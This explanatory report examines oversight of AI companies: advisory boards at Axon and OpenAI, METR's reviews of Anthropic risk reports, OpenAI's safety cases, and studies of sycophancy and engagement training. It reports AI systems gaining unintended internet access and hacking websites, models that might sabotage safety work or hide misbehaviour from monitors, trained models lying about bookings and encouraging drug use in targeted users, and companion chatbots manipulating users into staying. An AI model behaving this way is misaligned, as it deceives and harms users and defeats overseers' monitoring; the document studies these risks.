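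Drones have become a bigger part of Axon's business. In November 2026 it agreed to become the only distributor of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada, in a deal worth $1.2 billion (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S*). Axon promotes the drones as a way for police to respond faster. It designed ION as an attachment for drones, so the deal could also give it many potential customers if it revived ION.

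Meanwhile, another company has put armed drones into schools. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reported in July 2026 that schools in three states would have them in the coming academic year. Axon's old board had feared that a Taser drone would encourage competitors to sell weapons with fewer safeguards, but Axon's pause didn't keep competitors out of the market.

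### OpenAI's council and "adult mode"

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The council advises the company, asks questions and helps define what healthy interactions with AI should look like. OpenAI makes the final decisions, stating in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Before the council was formed, some members had informally advised OpenAI on which parental controls to build first and how to word messages to parents when a teenager seemed distressed.

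OpenAI's wellness council had eight members at its launch, mostly specialists in mental health, child development and technology. Belanger (2025), in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, pointed out that it had no suicide prevention expert. OpenAI's announcement page later listed only six members, without explaining the difference.

Within hours of the launch, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He hadn't warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. He argued that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". He also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

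OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, and the members reportedly opposed it unanimously. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to access it. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder describes a unanimous vote, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* mentions only a unanimous warning. OpenAI had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

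The worry about children had a technical basis. OpenAI planned to use software that predicts a user's age instead of checking everyone's identity. At one point the software classified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so at that rate it would have classified about 12 million of them as adults. Many would never have looked for erotic chats, but the age check wouldn't have stopped those who did. OpenAI could have made the software stricter, but that would have shut out more adults. The company said its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

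OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it had higher priorities. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company confirmed that the feature was on hold and said it wanted to research the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

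By September 2026 ChatGPT's adult-content option still had no launch date, and the limits on erotic content still applied, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026). OpenAI had by then launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that this version is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. It is the default for users OpenAI identifies as 13 to 17, so a teenager mistaken for an adult would not get these protections. In October Common Sense Media called the teen version an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

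### What the boards caused

At Axon, the board's advice alone didn't stop the drone, since Smith announced a more ambitious version within three weeks of the vote. Axon paused the project four days after the announcement, amid the resignations and a public outcry. Friedman and colleagues attribute the pause to the resignations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also thanked people who had protested on social media. EFF (2022) disclosed that one of its staff had sat on the board. Nobody can separate the effects of the resignations and the outcry over four days, particularly as the resignations were themselves a news story. The shareholder proposal came later, so it can't have caused the pause. Axon also gave up relatively little by pausing, because it had no finished product to withdraw.

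It is less clear that OpenAI's council stopped adult mode. The company kept working on the feature after the council objected, and shelved it about two months later, when it had several other reasons to do so.

The technology wasn't ready. Engineers had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content and found this hard to reverse safely. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). These problems could have delayed a launch even if every adviser had approved it.

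Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Employees doubted that erotica served the company's mission, and had warned of compulsive use and of chats displacing real relationships. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reported that investors' criticism and internal resistance had been the decisive reasons for shelving the plans.

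OpenAI's stated reason for waiting resembles the council's warning about emotional dependence, but the company's own staff had raised similar concerns. The council may have had more influence through the press. Its objections became public in March, shortly before OpenAI shelved the feature, and a phrase like "sexy suicide coach" tends to worry investors. The published accounts don't show whether the council changed anyone's mind.

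The clearest cases of direct influence are Axon's 2019 decision on facial recognition and the wording of OpenAI's messages to parents. In both cases, the advisers spoke up before the company had publicly committed to a different plan.

There is no sign that either board helped decide what its company rewarded. In the month OpenAI's council began work, the head of ChatGPT circulated a target for more daily users, but OpenAI's description of the council's role didn't mention such targets. Members could object to erotica as a feature, but their stated remit didn't include the desire for growth that had helped make it attractive.

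### Advice without a veto

| | Axon's AI Ethics Board | OpenAI's council |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Outside experts, with staff support from New York University's Policing Project | Outside experts; OpenAI mentions no separate legal entity |
| Members | 12, from law, policing, activism and research | Eight at launch, mainly from health and research |
| Information | Confidential product plans and a year-long review | Briefings and regular meetings with staff |
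| Power | Advisory, with a promise of consultation that Axon broke | Advisory; OpenAI makes the decisions |
| Pay | $5,000 a year and $5,000 per meeting, plus travel | Not given in OpenAI's announcement |
| Publication | Axon agreed to a public report on ION; members signed non-disclosure agreements | OpenAI promised to share what came out of the work, but not the advice itself |

Axon's board was formally stronger than OpenAI's council, mainly because Axon had promised to consult it and the board had an agreement to publish. When Axon broke its promise, the members could explain in detail what they had advised and why. OpenAI's council had no comparable arrangement, and the public learned of its objections from a newspaper.

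There are good arguments against giving either board a veto. A company is more likely to show unfinished plans to people who can't block them. Former members of Axon's board valued seeing products the company was only considering, and the power to veto ION would have given Axon a reason to consult them later or not at all. A company that had to accept a veto might also choose more agreeable members.

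A veto would also give a few unelected, part-time advisers a great deal of power. Four of Axon's 12 members thought the pilot could save lives, and if they were right, a veto could have prevented it from doing so. Whether adults may have erotic conversations with a chatbot is partly a question of personal freedom, on which psychologists have no special authority. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop", because a society decides what to forbid through law.

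When a company ignores a purely advisory board, the board's strongest response is to resign, which it can do only once. Axon lost its most independent critics this way and replaced them with a council under one of its own executives.

A power to delay would avoid some of these problems. If Axon's board could have postponed the announcement by 60 days, Smith would still have made the final decision, but after hearing the board's reasons and not in the days after Uvalde. Delay would have mattered less at OpenAI, where technical problems were already holding up the launch. A right to publish would have been more useful to the council, because its members could have explained their objections publicly in January, while OpenAI still intended to go ahead.

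## Outside reviewers of risk reports at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outside reviewers of the most advanced AI models now have much more access and independence than OpenAI's well-being council. They work inside the company, read internal documents and publish conclusions that it can't veto. Much of their work at Anthropic has been on risk reports, in which the company makes its case for how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe.

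### What a risk report claims

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Model 2, which only its staff use. Anthropic considers models that act against people's wishes when the stakes are high, automate AI research, or help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

The first of these dangers is a form of misalignment. Anthropic lists eight ways in which it could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model that helps with safety research might deliberately do the work badly, or a model used by a government might distort its decisions. Anthropic then breaks the risk from each type of misalignment into three factors:

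*risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

It rates these in words such as "low" and "somewhat likely". The evidence includes tests of what the models can do, experience with earlier models, and experiments in which researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave. Anthropic also monitors how its staff use the models.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that current models probably can't misbehave without leaving signs that Anthropic would notice. If that is true, the lack of such signs is reassuring. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Its individual claims pointed to a "very low" risk, but it rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain. It had rated the same danger "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026),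 a blog post on the security findings.

Anthropic also disclosed some failures, including a gap in the automated filters related to chemical and biological weapons that it hadn't noticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing so much that it could have kept private, but doubted that its monitoring was good enough to support its conclusions. Models had gained unintended internet access during an evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

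### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since a pilot in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as practice for possible future obligations. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by METR and one by Anthropic's own staff.

A later review, published by METR (2026) in May 2026, was more critical. It examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the models, but METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the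 lack of public reports of the model automating any important field, suggested that the model wasn't capable enough. Outsiders can't gather such evidence about a model that isn't on sale to the public, such as Model 2.

METR's review of the August report's section on misalignment followed on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well.

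This reason makes the agreement less reassuring than it first sounds. Suppose, on an invented scale, that misalignment has a 20% chance of occurring and would do 5 units of harm, half of which safeguards would prevent. The risk is

*0.2 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.5*

If a later model could do 100 times as much harm, the risk would rise to 50 even with equally good safeguards. A more capable model might also be harder to monitor, which would raise the third factor too. METR published its review three months after the date it applied to, and by then Anthropic had released a new model, Opus 5.

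Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good security reason to withhold them, since describing what monitoring misses could help someone exploit the gap. But anyone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. METR could warn readers about this without publishing the examples.

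Anthropic gave METR comments before publication. METR clarified some wording and improved part of its method, but didn't change its conclusions. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a separate reply. It had already acknowledged some of the same doubts in the risk report, writing that models might be better at hiding misbehaviour or recognising tests than it believed.

### Vetoes and redactions

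METR wrote the October review under old terms. It saw only the internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced new terms under which six METR employees would receive company equipment, a place to work and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave up its veto over their reports but may require narrow redactions. Anthropic explains its reasoning in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, but it can show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

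OpenAI made a similar announcement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and Transluce and Goodfire develop tools for understanding how models work internally.

| | METR's October review | Anthropic's new terms for METR | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
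| Access | The internal version of one report | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic could veto it | Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI may ask for a delay |
| Redactions | Anthropic could redact anything, but redacted nothing | Anthropic may redact sensitive information | OpenAI may redact confidential information |

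Anthropic's promise of narrow redactions was soon tested. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had seen far more information than in its October review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

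The redactions may have covered only a narrow kind of information, but they left readers with little of the best evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state which findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures help readers see where they have to take METR's word. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether METR chose the right one.

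The wider access produced a significant disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic writes its own thresholds and had revised this one since the previous report. It also makes the first judgement on whether a model has crossed them, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to look at the same data.

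### How independent the reviewers are

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company should host outside evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because a bank supervisor has legal powers, while Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there. Gyges also argued that METR had too few staff and was too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre where some of those people also have desks. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

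Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms, which remove the veto and bar evaluators from holding shares in the company. The terms don't change who grants access. METR has said in the past that it didn't claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight of them.

Still, METR seems willing to criticise Anthropic publicly. It has said that one of Anthropic's arguments was inadequate, that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked, and that the company might have missed its own warning threshold. But each time METR agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic could carry on as planned. A finding of high risk just before an important launch would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

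Nothing in the published terms lets METR stop a launch. Mowshowitz noted that the trust that elects directors of Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but hadn't done so. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has also criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. He also listed safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters on biology and a delay to its Mythos model. A reviewer that can only publish its findings depends on the company to take such precautions voluntarily.

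More access won't necessarily make the reviews better. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reported. (Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.) Repeating METR's November assessment would be difficult because another team would need Anthropic's permission to see the same evidence.

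### OpenAI's safety cases and reviews before release

OpenAI changed its own checkpoints after a series of incidents during the research stage. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under its safety rules. Then a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

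During the pause it published OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. For example, engineers might want to continue training a model that is becoming good at hacking. Their main claim might be that the training can't harm anyone outside the company. To support it, they would have to show that the model has no internet connection, that someone would notice if it got one, and that staff could stop the run in time. For the last claim, a timed drill would be better evidence than a written procedure. Reviewers can challenge each claim separately, and an unsupported claim is easier to spot than it would be in a long list of test scores.

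OpenAI wants structured documentation of this kind before it continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. OpenAI both writes the case and decides whether it is good enough. In Britain's nuclear industry, a government regulator assesses safety cases and can withhold permission.

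OpenAI set out the whole process in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to the public.

- **Research:** Training takes place without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported.
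- **Use by staff:** OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely.
- **Public release:** The safeguards at this stage cover both misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model itself.

The main improvement is that the first review comes well before release. OpenAI's checks on its April 2025 chat update were meant to decide whether to release it to the public, but a capable agent can do damage while only staff are using it. A release review would also never cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company doesn't intend to release. Anthropic also has a review before internal use, though Calvin has complained that its separate "frontier compliance framework" has no binding rules on the subject.

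Safety cases can also affect decisions sooner. Anthropic's August report described its models as of mid-July, and METR's reviews of it appeared in October and November, so the reviews could only influence later decisions. If engineers must finish a safety case before a training run continues, a weak case can delay the run.

### Do the reviews cover flattery and dependence?

Anthropic's risk report defines misalignment broadly, to cover any computation that could influence a model's output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would find clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution (Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave). This could easily include flattery, such as a chatbot praising a bad manuscript to please its author. But the risk calculation includes only catastrophic harm, so even a million such cases would add nothing to the total. Mowshowitz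 accepted Anthropic's rating for known misalignment only on the understanding that it left out a great deal of smaller harm.

OpenAI has given outside testers similar priorities. According to its account of its external testing, it arranged outside assessments of GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, efforts to undermine oversight, laboratory planning and hacking. Apollo Research assessed GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, according to its page *Scheming research*. If the scopes agreed with the embedded assessors are similar, they will include little on whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier.

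OpenAI deals with everyday harm mainly through other channels. Its staff test for emotional reliance, and on 30 October 2026 it published a community safety report and new protections for teenagers, listed separately on its *Safety* page. The outside reviewers with the most access have mostly examined other risks.

This division makes sense because some catastrophes can't be reversed and six people can't investigate everything. Outsiders also can't watch an agent working inside a company, whereas users noticed GPT-4o's flattery and posted examples within days. But dependence is harder for users to notice, and much of the best evidence about it is also inside the company, in usage records and A/B tests.

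Risk reviewers already examine training as well as outputs. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* included a section on training incentives, because a poorly chosen reward can lead a model to behave badly. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to help assess training processes as well as finished models, and Apollo Research has called for outside assessments of training runs. Reviewers could also inspect the rewards that lead a chatbot to flatter people. An assessor with access to OpenAI's training system could check how much weight user feedback now has and tell the public whether it has fallen since the GPT-4o update, without publishing the figure.

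## What users reward and what companies optimise

A company can enforce a limit on harmful output and still end up with a more flattering chatbot. In this invented example, the company now runs version A of its chatbot and may replace it with B or C.

| Version | Change in return visits | Replies with banned content | Replies that flatter the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 points | 0.5% | 10% |
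| B | +2 points | 0.8% | 25% |
| C | +4 points | 1.5% | 30% |

The company allows banned content in at most 1% of replies, so it rejects C. It then picks whichever remaining version brings more people back, which is B. The limit works as intended, since C would have produced almost twice as much banned content. But flattery rises from 10% of replies to 25%, because the company rewards return visits and does not penalise flattery.

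Now suppose the company subtracts 0.2 points from a version's score for every percentage point of flattery:

*A: 0 − 0.2 × 10 = −2*

*B: 2 − 0.2 × 25 = −3*

The company keeps A. C would also score −2, so the company still needs the limit on banned content to rule it out. With a penalty of 0.1 points, B wins again, −0.5 to −1. Someone has to decide how many return visits a flattering reply is worth, and a team judged by return visits will probably argue for a low figure.

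A second output limit, say a maximum of 15% flattery, would also have saved version A. Output controls can therefore work if the company measures the right thing, although it would still judge the team by return visits.

The example assumes that people return more often to a chatbot that flatters them, and that the flattery does them some harm. Researchers have tested both assumptions.

### Flattering advice

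Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The forum's judgments can be wrong, and companies have since replaced many of the models, which the researchers tested between March and August 2025.

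In the most realistic of three experiments in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to do the opposite. People who talked to the flattering version were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

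They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. An ordinary A/B test would detect the higher ratings but not the user's failure to apologise.

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The researchers varied the tone of the reply in one experiment and told some participants in the other that a person had written it. Neither change significantly affected how much flattery swayed people's judgement. Telling users that they are talking to AI, or making a chatbot sound less human, as Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy requires, may therefore do little to reduce the influence of flattery. They could still help with other problems, such as emotional attachment.

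The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared flattery only with a chatbot that told people they had behaved badly, so the results can't show whether people would prefer flattery to a tactful, balanced answer. The researchers didn't include a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as agreement. They also asked participants whether they would return but didn't check whether they did, and people may tire of constant praise. OpenAI's evidence on return visits is stronger, because its users did come back more often to the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

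### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps offer users an AI friend or partner, and most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six such apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app, exchanging four messages with the app's chatbot and then saying it was leaving.

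In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. This suggests that a company's business model matters, but one app is weak evidence. The audit can't show whether the companies designed these replies or the models learned them in training.

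The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read an exchange with one of the replies and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using an app that behaved this way. (The plain goodbye had slightly different wording in the two experiments.)

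| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds spent | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

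Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than a plain goodbye did, but mostly not because they were enjoying it. In three quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Some stayed to be polite. One asked, "Are you threatening me?", a reply that an engagement metric would count as a success.

The teaser about "one more thing" worked best, and it didn't make people any more likely to say they would quit. It worked just as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. A filter for threats and guilt would block the grabbed arm and the pleading but would probably pass the teaser, since it isn't offensive or false. A company that also watched its reviews and cancellations would likewise drop the clumsy tactics and keep the teaser.

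These were short conversations with paid participants, and a minute and a half is not long. The experiment shows that a chatbot can delay someone who wants to leave, but not how such replies would affect a person who heard them every night for a year.

### Chatbot use and loneliness

In a four-week trial, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes.

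Heavy users finished the month lonelier and more dependent on ChatGPT, and spent less time with other people. The researchers controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but they didn't assign anyone to heavy or light use, so they couldn't establish whether heavy use caused these differences. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so this doesn't prove a benefit.

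The conclusions about the voices are firmer because participants were assigned to them at random. The engaging voice increased use from about 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2. But a feature that increases use isn't necessarily bad for people. At the same level of use, people with that voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, although the advantage faded among heavy users.

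Other evidence favours chatbots. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that participants felt less lonely after each daily session over a week. On most days they were also less lonely than a control group, though loneliness in the control group fell as well. A chatbot that relieves loneliness for an evening could still deepen it over a year if it gradually replaces phone calls to friends.

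Companies could find out much more than outside researchers. A company could encourage a random group of heavy users more strongly to take breaks, then ask all its heavy users three months later how often they had seen friends. It could use the answers to help choose between product versions.

### Training on users' approval

With an A/B test, a company can only choose between versions that engineers have already made, but reinforcement learning on users' approval can produce behaviour that nobody designed.

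Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model is trained on user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies. The researchers trained it to give more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

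The study used four situations in which bad behaviour would please the user. In one, the user wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and liked being encouraged. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the user disliked being told about the error. In the other two, users asked whether to try something harmful or had strong political opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and told travellers that it had booked flights when it hadn't. The results show that ordinary training can quickly produce such behaviour when it is rewarded, even in a model that began with almost no tendency towards it. Because the researchers built these rewards into the simulation, the results don't show how often real users would reward the behaviour.

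Most real users probably wouldn't thank a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so in the drug-use setting the researchers made only 2% of the users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character, such as a tendency to depend on the chatbot, and encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. This is a serious problem for testing, because a model that gave harmful advice to 40% of that group and to nobody else would have an overall rate of 0.8%. That matches version B's rate of banned content and would pass the 1% limit.

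### Safety data and filters

The first of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix in safety data, which consisted of replies that people had already judged as better or worse. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the model was safer. The tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

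The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a filter to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the versions tested worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about reservations, but the model learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That would be harder for a user or an auditor to notice. In some other settings, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned the harmful behaviour from borderline cases that got through.

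Both remedies left the reward for approval in place. The models and the training method were also simpler than the ones companies use today, and a better filter might be more effective. The largest model tested, which had 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

They also let some trained models write out their reasoning before replying. The models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Instructing a model to care about people's well-being may therefore achieve little if training rewards something else.

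### How a small preference becomes a habit

Later researchers have looked more closely at reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training chatbots on people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most earlier evidence was observational, and that it was often unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or both made models more sycophantic.

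A simplified calculation shows how amplification can happen. Suppose people compare a frank reply with a flattering one and choose the flattering one 55% of the time. A common kind of reward model turns this into a difference in reward of

*ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2*

Engineers then train the chatbot to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If *β* is the weight of that penalty, the ideal result of training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by

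*e^(0.2 / β)*

With *β* = 0.1, the odds of flattery rise about 7.4-fold. A chatbot that flattered people half the time would then do it 88% of the time, even though people only slightly preferred flattery.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes changing the training so that the model agrees with users no more than it did before, but otherwise stays as close as possible to the model that normal training would have produced. A company would still have to measure agreement well, and some agreement is deserved, such as when a user says that Paris is the capital of France.

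The safety data that companies use can also favour agreement with the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Williams and colleagues had used HH-RLHF as part of their safety data, which may be one reason that data helped so little.

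Competition may add to the pressure. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes misalignment that emerges when models compete for audiences. A company that accepts fewer return visits for the sake of its users may lose some of those users to a competitor that doesn't.

### Engagement training at Meta

Meta has trained chatbots for engagement on a large scale. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta engineers Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how they did this with the AI characters people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They aimed to increase "engagement breadth", roughly the share of days on which people used the product, and "engagement depth", or how much people did when they used it.

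In each cycle, annotators compared replies and chose the more engaging one. The engineers trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the chatbot to score well on it. They tested the new version on real users for a week. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of the eight released versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

The company in the invented example did something close to this. A new model had to pass automated safety checks and a red-team review before release, and after that the company judged its success mainly by engagement. The engineers also tracked habits such as lecturing the user, refusing harmless requests and overusing emojis. Their published list of measures doesn't include flattery or dependence. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, which they counted as an improvement. It may well have been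 one, but that measure can't distinguish warmth from flattery.

Nie and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that output tests can change training. They found that people often gave a thumbs-up during the pleasantries at the end of a conversation, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups would favour flattery. OpenAI had run into trouble with a similar signal in its GPT-4o update. The Meta engineers decided to use their signal only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward.

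They also learned from the failed release of their twelfth version. Their reward model, trained on data from real users, scored it above its predecessor about 71% of the time, yet engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Training had fitted the new version to the reward model more than to the users, and it used far too many emojis. The engineers changed the training data and the annotators' instructions, and afterwards tried to keep each new version's win rate on the reward model below 65%. OpenAI went further and turned a test for sycophancy into a reward signal when it trained GPT-5.

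Tests can change what a model learns if someone acts on the results. But Meta's goal was still engagement, and engineers noticed the problem with the emojis partly because engagement fell. They would have had less reason to remove an undesirable behaviour that kept people talking to the model.

### Pressure to hold back

Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because users like it. A chatbot's behaviour can also drive users away and damage a company's reputation, which this argument leaves out. In De Freitas and colleagues' study, needy and threatening chatbot replies made people more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. One participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, where other people called the chatbot "clingy" and compared it to former partners. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days of similar public mockery.

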